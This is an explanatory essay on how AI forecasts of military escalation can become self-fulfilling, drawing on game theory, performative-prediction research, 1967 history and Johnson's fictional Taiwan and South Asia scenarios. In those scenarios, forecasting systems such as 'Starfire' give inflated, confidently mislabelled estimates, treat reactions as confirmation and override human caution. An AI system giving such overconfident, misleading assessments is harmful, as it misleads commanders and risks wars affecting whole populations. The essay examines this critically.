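# When AI forecasts of military escalation shape the crises they predict

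## What military forecasting systems do and why a forecast can change events

Military forecasting means estimating what an opposing force will do next, such as whether, where and how soon it will attack. Intelligence staffs long did this work by hand, and armed forces are now giving parts of it to software. The software is usually part of a decision-support system, which gathers information and offers assessments or options to the people who decide. Such a system may produce an escalation forecast, which estimates whether, when or how an adversary will intensify a conflict.

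Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of an attack can change the event it predicts. The people deciding whether to attack are watching the side that makes the forecast, and if that side acts on it, by moving troops for example, their decision may change. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people acting on it help cause the predicted event, and self-defeating if they help prevent it.

### From a satellite image to an adversary's reaction

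Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, are having a tense month. A's satellites photograph a military base in B, and software counts the vehicles and compares the count with the base's normal routine. Companies already sell products for this step. *AI in Real Use* (2026), a brochure from the French defence company Thales, describes a tool called MINDS that turns detections in images into time series and alerts analysts when activity at a site departs from its usual pattern.

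Suppose the count shows three times the normal number of fuel trucks. The increase is a warning indicator, an observable sign that analysts treat as evidence of a coming attack. A model combines it with other indicators (radio traffic, road closures, cancelled leave) and estimates a 30 per cent chance of an attack within two weeks, up from 5 per cent the week before.

An officer copies the 30 per cent into a briefing but leaves out much of what it depended on. The figure depended on which past cases the model's builders chose, how much weight the model gives to fuel trucks, and an assumption about what A itself would do during those two weeks. Few briefings would spell out that assumption. The commander can ask for more reconnaissance, telephone the other side, or change A's alert posture, meaning how ready its forces are to fight and how visible that readiness is to others. This commander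 chooses the last, fuelling the aircraft and moving air-defence batteries towards the border.

B's satellites photograph all of it. Nobody in B sees the 30 per cent forecast or knows that the commander thought an attack unlikely and was only being careful. B's analysts record the fuelled aircraft and the batteries as warning indicators, and whatever B does in response appears in A's images the next morning.

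The assumption about A's own conduct matters because A's response to the forecast can change the chance of attack. Suppose the true chance was 10 per cent as long as A left its forces alone, but the model put it at 30 per cent. If the alert frightens B and raises the chance to 30 per cent, the forecast has become accurate because A reacted to it. Suppose instead that 30 per cent was right to begin with, and the alert convinces B that it has lost the advantage of surprise. The chance falls to 10 per cent, B most likely does not attack, and A's officers conclude that the model is alarmist.

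Forecasts that can change events are hard to grade. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the alert. An attack after an alert makes the forecast look correct, and quiet makes it look like a false alarm, whether or not the alert produced the result. If developers retrain a model on these outcomes, it will learn from them as though nobody had acted on its forecasts.

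### Why a defensive step looks like a threat

A moved its air-defence batteries to protect its cities. The same batteries can also shoot at B's aircraft over B's own territory, and a country about to bomb its neighbour would want that protection against retaliation. B cannot tell from a photograph which purpose A has in mind. If B then moves its missiles out of their depots so that A cannot destroy them, A cannot tell whether B is protecting the missiles or preparing to fire them. Both countries are now less safe, though neither wants a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to defend itself look threatening to the other.

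The danger of the dilemma depends heavily on the advantage of striking first. Pre-emption means attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. Suppose A would lose 100 units if B struck first, 60 if A struck first (B would hit back with whatever survived), and nothing if neither attacked. If A waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the probability that B attacks, so once that probability passes 60 per cent, striking first brings the smaller loss. A forecast that rises from 50 to 70 per cent therefore gives A's leaders a reason to strike first, even if B's plans have not changed.

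The result is very different if A's forces can survive a first strike, so that A loses 100 units whichever side starts the war. Striking first is then the worse choice at any forecast probability of attack below certainty. When this holds for both countries, there is crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Leaders do not decide by such calculations, which leave out law, conscience, allies and the chance that the enemy backs down. Still, the example suggests that an inflated forecast does the most harm when both sides' forces are vulnerable on the ground and powerful once launched.

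### Capability and intent

Analysts separate an adversary's capability, what it can do, from its intent, what it means to do. Software can help much more with capability, because sensors can count tanks, runways and fuel stocks, and physics limits how far and how fast forces can move.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI decision support for commanders, compares forecasts of war with forecasts of weather. People have long observed the weather, they measure it densely, and it follows physical laws that scientists understand reasonably well, yet it is reliably predictable only a week or so ahead. The impact point of a ballistic missile is a good subject for prediction because physics determines the trajectory. Human decisions are more complex, less well understood and only partly observable, and the paper recommends extra scrutiny for any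 system that claims to predict them.

Intent is hard to infer, even with more sensors. The same fuel trucks arrive for an exercise and for an invasion. Leaders who plan to attack hide it, and leaders who don't may bluff. They may also not have decided yet, so there is no decision to detect. Probasco and colleagues compare some of the uncertainty about an enemy's next move to a coin flip. Many flips can show that heads comes up half the time, but not how the next flip will land. They also compare the problem to guessing an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors, where the opponent wants the guess to be wrong. They contrast this with a Russian statement about the prospect of AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment".

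Training data is also scarce. A model that recognises trucks can learn from a huge number of images, and a person can check each label. To learn what precedes a decision to attack, a model would need records of many crises, including what the leaders intended at the time. Wars between states have a low base rate (how often an event happens in general), so there are few examples to learn from. Records that would reveal intent often stay secret for decades, and older cases involve different governments and weapons. Even with plentiful data, models can fail when circumstances change. Probasco and colleagues note that models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to go wrong in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also cite research that found very few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.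 Commanders still receive unvalidated models as aids to thinking.

A policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends using AI for narrow questions that suit it and leaving the interpretation of an adversary's intent to people. The brief describes a dilemma in which decision-makers adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the enemy but become uncertain about when the AI will fail and what will follow. The advice is sound but limited, because human analysts can also misread intent when they work from the same thin record and face the same bluffs.

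### What armed forces use at the end of 2026

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could enter a decision to go to war. In automated self-defence, a machine calculates and carries out an action that amounts to starting a war. In decision support, software supplies predictions or recommendations and people make the final decision. Erskine and Miller consider a more direct role for existing AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", and mention reported trials of attack prediction, including work by the American company Rhombus Power. Most publicly documented uses, however, are a step earlier, in collecting data, finding targets and drafting text.

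The United States has published the most about its plans. In a memorandum of 9 January, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), set out an AI Acceleration Strategy built on seven projects. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Ender's Foundry is to speed up AI-based simulation. Project Grant is the most relevant to forecasting. Its stated purpose is to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memorandum does not elaborate. If the phrase means adjusting military pressure and measuring how an adversary responds, the project would cause some of the behaviour it then has to interpret.

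Under the heading "Speed Wins", the memorandum instructs the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It requires project leaders to report deployment speed every month and calls for the newest commercial models to be available to the forces within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to test how a new model responds when an officer asks about an adversary's plans.

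The system with the best-documented use is Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. A senior Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The growth coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and at the end of November Poland signed a contract for it (Adamowski, 2026,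 *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

These figures come from the officials themselves and measure how much the system did, not how often it was right. The officials in Harper's report also do not describe Maven as forecasting an adversary's intent. Maven affects escalation less directly, by assembling the picture from which a person or another program makes the forecast. An adversary who knows how quickly Maven can turn that picture into targets also has reason to worry about striking second.

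GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a portal that lets Pentagon staff use commercial language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text. It had more than two million users in one week, out of a workforce of about three million, as Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). The Department of War's January press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, named Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples of the models on offer, but Grok joined the portal only at the end of August, together with ChatGPT, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). ChatGPT is approved for unclassified work, as Tucker noted in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Anyone with access can ask such a model what an adversary will do next, but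 the user counts don't measure how many people do.

The evidence on China consists largely of procurement requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Some are for software that would use news, social media and business data to predict social unrest and political tensions. One is for a tool for tabulating events and "predicting the future direction of such events". Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for prototypes, and a request does not prove that a working system followed. Western writing on the subject repeatedly mentions StarSee, a China-based vendor. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues say its "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System" offers to integrate intelligence for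 commanders, but they are describing what the company markets. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future, concludes that it remains unclear how far the Chinese military will build generative AI into its intelligence work.

Europe's best-known example is ANTICIPE, which began as a joint project of universities and industry. *AI in support of complex decision-making* (Desclaux, 2019), a presentation by a retired lieutenant general, includes a diagram of the system's planned functions, among them analysis of an adversary's behaviour and actions. Thales now presents ANTICIPE as an assistant that processes data from many sources and recommends courses of action. The company aims to cut the decision cycle from 24 hours to minutes and to let the same staff handle 100 times more information. In a trial during a NATO exercise in October 2023, a shadow headquarters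 of ten people using ANTICIPE worked alongside a command of 1,000. Thales reports that evaluators compared the two but does not give the result.

Even software that only summarises the news could affect a crisis. A government that wants to signal restraint chooses its words and troop movements for people on the other side to interpret. If a program sorts those signals first, some may never reach the people they were meant for. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul expect China's interest in such systems to complicate established ways of controlling escalation.

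Some people expect forecasts to feed escalation spirals, in which each side acts on its estimate, the other takes the action as evidence of hostility, and both estimates rise. Others expect better information to stop leaders from mistaking an exercise for an attack and to give them enough warning to hold talks.

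## Two forecasting systems watching each other over Taiwan

*GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink* (Johnson, 2026) examines what might happen if generative AI, such as language models that produce new text, images and scenarios, advised leaders in a nuclear crisis. James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, describes a fictional crisis in which the United States and China each use a forecasting system to estimate the risk of escalation. Each country acts on its own system's estimate, and its actions raise the other system's estimate.

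Johnson begins by separating forecasting from foresight. Forecasters estimate how likely a near-term event is. People who practise foresight imagine many futures, including improbable ones, so that a surprise does less damage. They do not present those futures as predictions. A generative system can do both at once, giving a percentage alongside a vivid simulation of the event. Johnson calls the result "synthetic foresight" and expects officers under pressure to treat the simulation as if it were a measurement. The article describes three ways this could make a crisis worse.

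Repeated simulation can make extreme scenarios seem normal. Intelligence officials have often been reluctant to predict rare disasters because such predictions usually turn out wrong, but software can generate them continuously. Johnson's example is a model that keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to US naval activity in the Taiwan Strait. The outcome may be implausible by historical standards, but planners who see it often enough may write it into their plans, where it stays after everyone has forgotten its source.

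The software could also misattribute intent. After the US strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar but took care to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint. Johnson suggests that a generative system might have classed the same strike simply as aggression. This is conjecture, since he does not report running any system on the case, but it illustrates his concern that a system could confidently label an ambiguous act.

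The remaining mechanism is feedback, an escalation spiral in which each side's reaction to a forecast becomes an input to the other side's next forecast. Johnson thinks the three mechanisms reinforce one another because people who already find a catastrophe easy to imagine are quicker to accept a label of hostile intent and act on it.

### The crisis step by step

The Taiwan scenario is set in 2028. China has held a series of military drills, and a US carrier strike group has moved closer to the island to show support. At US Pacific Command, a system called Starfire displays a warning of an 82 per cent probability that Chinese missiles will strike Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. It has combined satellite images, intercepted communications, social media and records of past Chinese behaviour, and has never shown such a high figure.

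An intelligence officer says the activity could be a show of force, a large drill or an attempt at deterrence. Another officer points out that the system has been wrong before and that diplomatic back channels are still open. The admiral in charge answers that there is no time for doubt and mentions Pearl Harbor. Meanwhile, Starfire shows projected missile arcs and a simulation of China's decision-making. The Americans raise their alert level, send more forces to the region, and disperse aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons to hardened airfields.

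Chinese commanders watch this through their own AI monitoring systems and interpret it as preparation for a decapitation strike, an attack meant to destroy a country's leadership or its means of commanding its forces. China's system reports an "updated" probability of 91 per cent that the United States will strike within 48 hours, half the window in the American warning, and recommends readying forces to attack American weapons. China mobilises its missile brigades, including mobile launchers. Starfire treats the mobilisation as support for its original warning and raises its estimate to 95 per cent. Officers who urge caution have their views dismissed as "human noise". The story ends before anyone fires.

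Johnson's second scenario follows the same course in South Asia in 2029, after a bombing in Kashmir. An Indian system gives a 74 per cent chance that Pakistan is preparing "nuclear signalling" within 72 hours, based on night-time fuel convoys and road closures near missile brigades. A senior analyst objects that the convoys match Pakistan's annual exercise and that nobody has seen warheads joined to missiles. India disperses some forces anyway and tries to do it quietly. Pakistan's system detects the moves and gives an 81 per cent chance that India is preparing a decapitation strike. Pakistan then announces a "readiness check", moves a missile battery and closes two bases. The Indian system treats all of this as confirmation.

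Johnson presents both scenarios as stress tests for ideas, and neither is evidence that such a crisis would happen. Johnson wrote them with help from language models, including ChatGPT, partly to see how such models portray a nuclear crisis. The article acknowledges a complaint that stories written by language models tend to be too tidy and to lean towards escalation. Experiments with models in simulated crises have also examined the lean towards escalation. The models may therefore have made Johnson's plots tidier or more escalatory. Johnson had used the method before, in a paper for the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) that imagined a "2030 Flash War" in the same strait.

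The admiral, frightened of another Pearl Harbor, might have given the same orders after reading a typed report from a human analyst. Johnson attributes the decision to the precise percentage, the moving images and the countdown clock. Research on how people defer to machines makes that plausible, but a fictional scenario cannot show how much each of them mattered. Not every admiral would react the same way, either. In a later article, *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), Johnson argues that leaders who think flexibly and in probabilities will handle the same machine advice very differently from leaders attached to a doctrine. Johnson also cites the scholars Holmes and Wheeler, who expect AI's "detached and unemotional analysis" to help leaders understand an opponent and find room for restraint.

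### From 82 to 95 per cent

Arithmetic can test one step in the scenario, Starfire's last update. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, compares how often the evidence would appear if a hypothesis were true with how often it would appear if the hypothesis were false. Here the hypothesis is that China had already decided to attack before the American alert, and the evidence is the mobilisation of the missile brigades.

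At 82 per cent, the odds of an attack are 82 to 18, or about 4.6 to 1. At 95 per cent they are 19 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two frequencies, so the ratio behind Starfire's update must be about 4.2:

$$\frac{0.82}{0.18}\times 4.2\approx\frac{0.95}{0.05}$$

The update implies that mobilisation is 4.2 times as likely from a country that plans to attack as from one that doesn't. That might be about right in a quiet month, when a country with no plan to attack has little reason to ready its missiles. But the United States had just dispersed nuclear-capable aircraft and sent more forces towards China, and a country that feared an attack would mobilise too.

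Suppose China would mobilise 95 per cent of the time if it planned to attack, and 90 per cent of the time if it had no such plan but had just seen the American alert. Among 100 crises with the same evidence at Starfire's first warning, China plans to attack in 82 and mobilises in about 78 of those. In the other 18 it has no such plan, but it still mobilises in about 16. China therefore plans to attack in 78 of the 94 crises in which it mobilises, so the estimate should rise from 82 to about 83 per cent. An estimate of 95 per cent would be justified only if China mobilised in just 4 or so of the 18 crises in which it had no plan to attack.

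Starfire's mistake is false confirmation, which means treating an adversary's reaction to one's own moves as independent evidence of what the adversary already intended. A single instance raises the estimate from 82 to 95 per cent, both of which are alarming figures. Repeating the mistake distorts the estimate more. In the table, the estimate starts at a modest 30 per cent and the two sides go through three rounds of alert and mobilisation.

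| Mobilisations seen | Estimate if each is 4.2 times likelier from an attacker | Estimate if each is 1.06 times likelier (95 per cent against 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 31% |
| 2 | 88% | 32% |
| 3 | 97% | 34% |

In the middle column, an analyst goes from doubt to near certainty after learning only that the adversary responds to alerts. Starfire's opening figure of 82 per cent may contain some of this error too, because the American carrier group had moved closer before the warning appeared, and some of the Chinese activity that Starfire counted could have been a response to the carrier. China's 91 per cent may contain the same error, but Johnson does not give the figure it replaced, so we cannot calculate the size of that update.

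A forecaster using Bayes' rule can tell an attacker from a frightened defender by looking for signs that the defender would not show. The analyst in the South Asian scenario does this by asking whether warheads have been joined to missiles. Even a thousand fuel convoys would not settle whether an attack is coming, because an exercise needs fuel too.

False confirmation is an error about what the adversary had already decided, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast may be correct. On the figures above, after the mobilisation there is about a 17 per cent chance that China had no plan to attack before the alert. If the alert frightened China into striking first in roughly seven out of ten such cases, the probability of an attack really would be 95 per cent, as Starfire forecast, but the United States would have caused part of that risk.

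The admiral would see the same 95 per cent on the screen in both cases, but each calls for a different decision. If the rise is false confirmation, the admiral should disregard it. If the danger has really grown, disregarding the rise would be reckless, and the admiral might reduce the danger by visibly undoing the alert.

Johnson's two scenarios also differ in whether the forecast comes true. No missile has hit Guam or Okinawa when the Taiwan story ends, so Starfire's forecast has gained apparent support without coming true. In the other story, India's precautions largely produce what its system predicted, which was only nuclear signalling. A missile battery moved during a public readiness check comes close to that.

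### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Nuclear strategists have long asked whether an alert can frighten a peaceful country into attacking. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. The version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot in self-defense, because he knows that the other is also afraid and may shoot first for the same reason.

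Intuitively, such fears should build on each other, so that a small chance of attack grows with every round of "he thinks we think he'll attack". Schelling tested this idea with a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness, error or a misjudged motive.

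If that chance is 0.2 on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.40, so both hold back and their fears do not grow. If one side's chance rises to 0.8, its opponent expects −0.14 from holding back and 0.10 from attacking, and so attacks. The first side foresees this and attacks as well. With these payoffs, both sides attack once that chance passes 0.5 for either of them. Two rational players who share the same information therefore either stay at peace or go straight to war, without a spiral of growing fear.

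Schelling found the gradual spiral only after changing the assumptions. If fear makes the householder's trigger finger less steady, the burglar has more to fear, and the two can frighten each other into shooting. Military warning systems can create a similar spiral. They can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A more worried government will usually accept weaker evidence as proof of an attack. That makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its opponent reason to lower its own standard of evidence. Both end up less safe than if they had left their systems alone. They would both benefit from agreeing to require stronger evidence, but neither can check what standard the other will apply when a warning comes.

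A forecasting system such as Starfire is a warning system in Schelling's sense, and the level at which officers act on its estimate is the standard of proof. In the example of countries A and B, where a side would lose 60 units by striking first and 100 by being struck first, a rational side would set that level at 60 per cent. Every figure in the Taiwan scenario is higher.

Suppose the country protects its forces, by putting aircraft in hardened shelters or missiles on submarines, so that being struck first means a loss of 70. The level rises to 60 divided by 70, or about 86 per cent. Neither Starfire's first estimate of 82 per cent nor the correct update to 83 now favours a strike, but the false update to 95 still does. This protection is therefore enough to offset a high forecast, but not a high forecast combined with a misreading of the response. Protection good enough to make the two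 losses equal would bring the crisis stability Schelling hoped for. He argued that if retaliatory forces could survive an attack, neither side would be strongly tempted to go first, and there would be less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm.

The spiral returns among calculating leaders when later models drop Schelling's assumption that each side knows how dangerous the other is. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011), each of two leaders chooses between a hawkish and a dovish action. Being hawkish has a cost that differs from leader to leader, and each leader knows only their own. To illustrate how fear spreads with invented numbers, suppose that costs are distributed evenly from 0 to 100, that a hawk gains 10 against a dovish opponent, and that a dove loses 90 against a hawkish one. The 10 per cent of leaders whose cost is below 10 are then hawkish whatever they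 expect the other leader to do.

A leader with a cost of 15 prefers peace but faces a 10 per cent risk of meeting one of those hawks. Being dovish has an expected loss of 9. Being hawkish has an expected loss of 6, because the leader loses 15 but has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10. So this leader turns hawkish, as does everyone else with a cost below 18. Now 18 per cent of leaders are hawkish, so leaders with slightly higher costs become afraid and turn hawkish too. The process stops only when half of all leaders are hawkish. If a dove stood to lose 110 instead of 90 when meeting a hawk, it would continue until everyone was hawkish.

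Baliga and Sjöström also found that if leaders can exchange messages before acting, the probability of peace can come close to one, even though leaders can lie without penalty. Leaders with middling costs have a reason to admit to being tough, because doing so settles what the other side will do, which they badly want to know. Once they have identified themselves, most of the leaders who still send friendly messages are sincere. The result holds only if leaders who want conflict for its own sake are rare. This finding gives some reason to take seriously the open back channels that Johnson's characters mention and then ignore.

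Scholars disagree about how often peaceful states fight each other out of fear. The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from a model of a single encounter that these tragic conflicts are probably a small share of all conflicts, and that the share shrinks as information improves. That would favour the optimists about AI forecasting. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) discusses Kydd's result but reaches a different one for states that face each other repeatedly. In its model, tragic conflict can remain likely even when misperceptions become very rare.

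If both sides know that a misperception has occurred, they eventually return to cooperation. If only one side knows what it saw, the other cannot tell a justified response from unprovoked hostility, and a single mistake can trap them in lasting conflict. Two secret forecasting systems seem to fit the second case. In Johnson's story, the Chinese commanders never learn about the 82 per cent, and the Americans never learn that China took the dispersal for a decapitation strike.

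### Forecasts that their own effects prove right

The models of fear describe what leaders do, while machine learning researchers have separately studied what happens to the forecaster. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the predicted outcome. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

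When a model no longer fits the facts, the usual response is to retrain it on newer data, which already reflect people's reactions to the old model. Retraining may eventually reach what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point, a model that best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining it again returns the same model. If the forecast is a single probability, it is stable when it equals the risk it produces.

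Suppose the true risk of attack in a certain kind of crisis is 0.10 plus 0.6 times the forecast, because a higher forecast leads to a more visible alert and a more frightened adversary. A developer starts with a forecast of 0.10. Commanders react mildly, and attacks follow in 16 per cent of crises. The developer retrains the model to forecast 0.16, and the rate rises to about 0.20, then to about 0.22. The figures settle where forecast and risk are equal:

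$$f=0.10+0.6f,\qquad f=\frac{0.10}{0.4}=0.25$$

If the forecast starts at 0.82, retraining brings it down to the same value, 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single probability scored by squared error, this means the true risk must always change by less than the forecast does. At 0.25 the forecast is calibrated, since attacks follow in 25 out of every 100 crises. Yet 15 of those 25 attacks would not have happened if the forecast had been zero.

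In the second example, commanders order a full alert when the forecast reaches 0.6, and the adversary is very likely to respond to a full alert by attacking. The true risk of attack is 0.05 when the forecast is below 0.6, and 0.9 otherwise. A developer whose first model forecasts 0.3 will see few attacks and retrain it towards 0.05. Another developer, facing the same adversary, starts with a model that forecasts 0.7. Commanders order the alert, attacks follow 90 per cent of the time, and retraining raises the forecast to 0.9. Both models are now stable and perfectly calibrated, so each developer can show an excellent record, even though the second has helped to cause a war in most of the crises its model has covered.

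*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data that result from using a stable model never contradict it. The same is true of the 0.9 model. To find contrary evidence, its developer would have to see what happens when nobody raises the alert, but somebody always raises it as long as the forecast is 0.9.

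Some forecasts have no stable point. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event never happens if the forecast is at least one half and always happens if it is lower, so repeated retraining moves the forecast back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. A military version would be an adversary who attacks only when the other side is unprepared. The system would forecast an attack, and the resulting alert would prevent it. After retraining on that outcome, the system would forecast no attack, the alert would end, and the adversary would attack.

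Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether anyone can forecast an event that the forecast itself affects. Oskar Morgenstern thought that public economic forecasts could not in general be accurate, because people would act to defeat them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that forecasts could influence events and still be calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that developers can find such forecasts efficiently, even when people react to them abruptly.

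The same paper shows how little calibration may be worth. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is always within one percentage point of whatever the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always announces about 50 per cent is almost perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information. Announcing either 0 or 100 per cent every time would be right 99 times in 100. If the event were a war, the forecaster would in effect be choosing whether it happened, and accuracy would give no reason to prefer peace. This is a problem for a research programme that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, describes as a search for models that work well on the data they induce, as the 0.9 model does.

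Calibration alone therefore cannot expose a self-fulfilling forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical medical case to show that other measures of accuracy may fail too. A hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, but they no longer receive it and die sooner. The model then distinguishes short survivors from long ones even better, because its use has widened the gap in their survival.

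Their mathematics also suggests a test. A model that is well calibrated both before and after people start to use it cannot have changed the outcomes, so a self-fulfilling model should be less well calibrated in one period than in the other. In the first invented example, a final forecast of 0.25 would be much too high for older crises in which a low forecast had left the attack rate close to 0.10. Hospitals have enough patients to make that comparison, but no pair of rival states has had enough comparable crises. By ordinary statistical standards, telling a rate of 10 per cent from one of 25 per cent would take about 100 crises in each period.

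### What has to hold for a spiral

All of these examples assume that the adversary sees the reaction to the forecast. It may not see an order to recheck satellite images or to keep a submarine at sea longer. In Johnson's story, India attempts a quiet dispersal but Pakistan's system detects it, and cheap satellite imagery makes such detection more likely. Keeping a precaution secret also means that it cannot deter the adversary.

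The adversary must also read the reaction as hostile. Around Taiwan, that happens even without software. Acemoglu and Wolitzky recount that when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in 2022, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a significant escalation. In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's new president took office, China held exercises around the island. Phua (2026), in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, recalls that governments in the region increased their monitoring and paid new attention to military readiness while China's intentions remained uncertain. Neither episode led to war, so suspicion and visible military activity are not enough to cause one.

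Finally, the adversary needs a reason to move first. Germany had one in 1914 because its war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. Russia's mobilisation therefore triggered a German attack on France, despite Russian assurances that the mobilisation was not directed against Germany. Baliga and Sjöström cite the case as an example of mutual fear. Their later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2020), finds that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict would do little harm and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to hold back. In that case, an American alert could make a Chinese attack less likely, and Starfire's forecast would tend to be self-defeating.

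Johnson does not say what either country would gain by firing first, but fear of a decapitation strike could give China a motive. Commanders who expect to lose the ability to give orders cannot count on retaliating later, even if their missiles are well protected. The American dispersal made US aircraft harder to destroy on the ground, which gave the Americans less reason to strike first. But it would have given the Chinese more reason to do so, by persuading them that they might soon be unable to strike at all.

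## Warnings of war in the Middle East in 1967 and 1973

In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was about to attack Syria. The report was false, but Egypt sent troops into the Sinai desert, and on 5 June Israel attacked Egypt. In October 1973 Israeli military intelligence had plenty of evidence that Egypt and Syria were preparing to attack, but until a few hours before the war began it kept telling the government that war was unlikely. Human analysts made both forecasts without software. Historians know how these two crises ended and have read some of the meeting minutes, whereas Johnson's Taiwan story stops before anyone fires.

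### From a false report to a first strike

In the spring of 1967 Syria was backing guerrilla raids into Israel, and Israel was retaliating. According to the CIA's once-secret study *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970), Israeli aircraft struck deeper inside Syria on 7 April than ever before, and on 12 May Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, threatened a severe response if the raids continued. These events made it easy to believe Soviet officials when they told Egypt on 13 May that an Israeli attack was coming.

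The Soviets passed on the warning through at least three channels, according to Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, which draws on Egyptian records. They told Anwar Sadat, then speaker of Egypt's parliament, as he was passing through Moscow, and they also told Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry in Cairo. They put the Israeli force at about 11 brigades, though Parker (1992) notes in *The June War* that other accounts range from 10 to 13. A brigade usually has a few thousand soldiers, so the Soviets were claiming that tens of thousands of troops had gathered near a short border. An Egyptian message that the CIA intercepted gave dates for the attack, between 17 and 21 May, and passed on Soviet advice to prepare, stay calm and avoid a fight with Israel.

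Egypt, which had signed a defence pact with Syria the previous November, acted on the warning but ignored the advice. On 14 May it put its forces on the highest alert and began moving two armoured divisions into Sinai, which had in practice been a demilitarised buffer since the 1956 war (Karsh, *An Inevitable Conflict*, 2017). In his battle order, Egypt's commander, Field Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer, gave "huge Israeli troop concentrations" as the reason (reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library, *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai*, 1967).

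The same day, the Egyptian chief of staff, General Muhammad Fawzi, flew to Syria. He found no Israeli concentrations, and the Syrians were less alert than an army awaiting an invasion would be. When Fawzi told Amer this on 15 May, Amer showed no reaction. Egyptian military intelligence and UN inspectors also found nothing, according to Karsh, and Israel three times invited the Soviet ambassador to visit the border, without success. The troops kept moving even though Egypt's own check had given the right answer in about a day.

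On 16 May Fawzi asked the commander of the UN Emergency Force to withdraw its soldiers from their observation posts along the border, saying that Egyptian troops were in Sinai ready to act if Israel attacked an Arab country. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records the request. Egypt then demanded that the whole force leave, and the UN secretary-general agreed. The Center for Israel Education's *May 19, 1967* puts the force at 3,500 troops. On 22 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran, the entrance to the gulf that leads to Israel's southern port. According to Sadat's memoir, Nasser had told his cabinet that the troops in Sinai made the chances of war fifty-fifty, and that closing the straits would make it "a 100 percent certainty".

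The CIA analysts found that Israel reinforced its frontiers and mobilised its reserves only after Egypt had begun its build-up, and that Israel was close to full mobilisation by 26 May. Three days later, Egypt's UN ambassador was still repeating the Soviet claim. By then he could point to a large Israeli mobilisation, but Egypt's own moves had prompted it.

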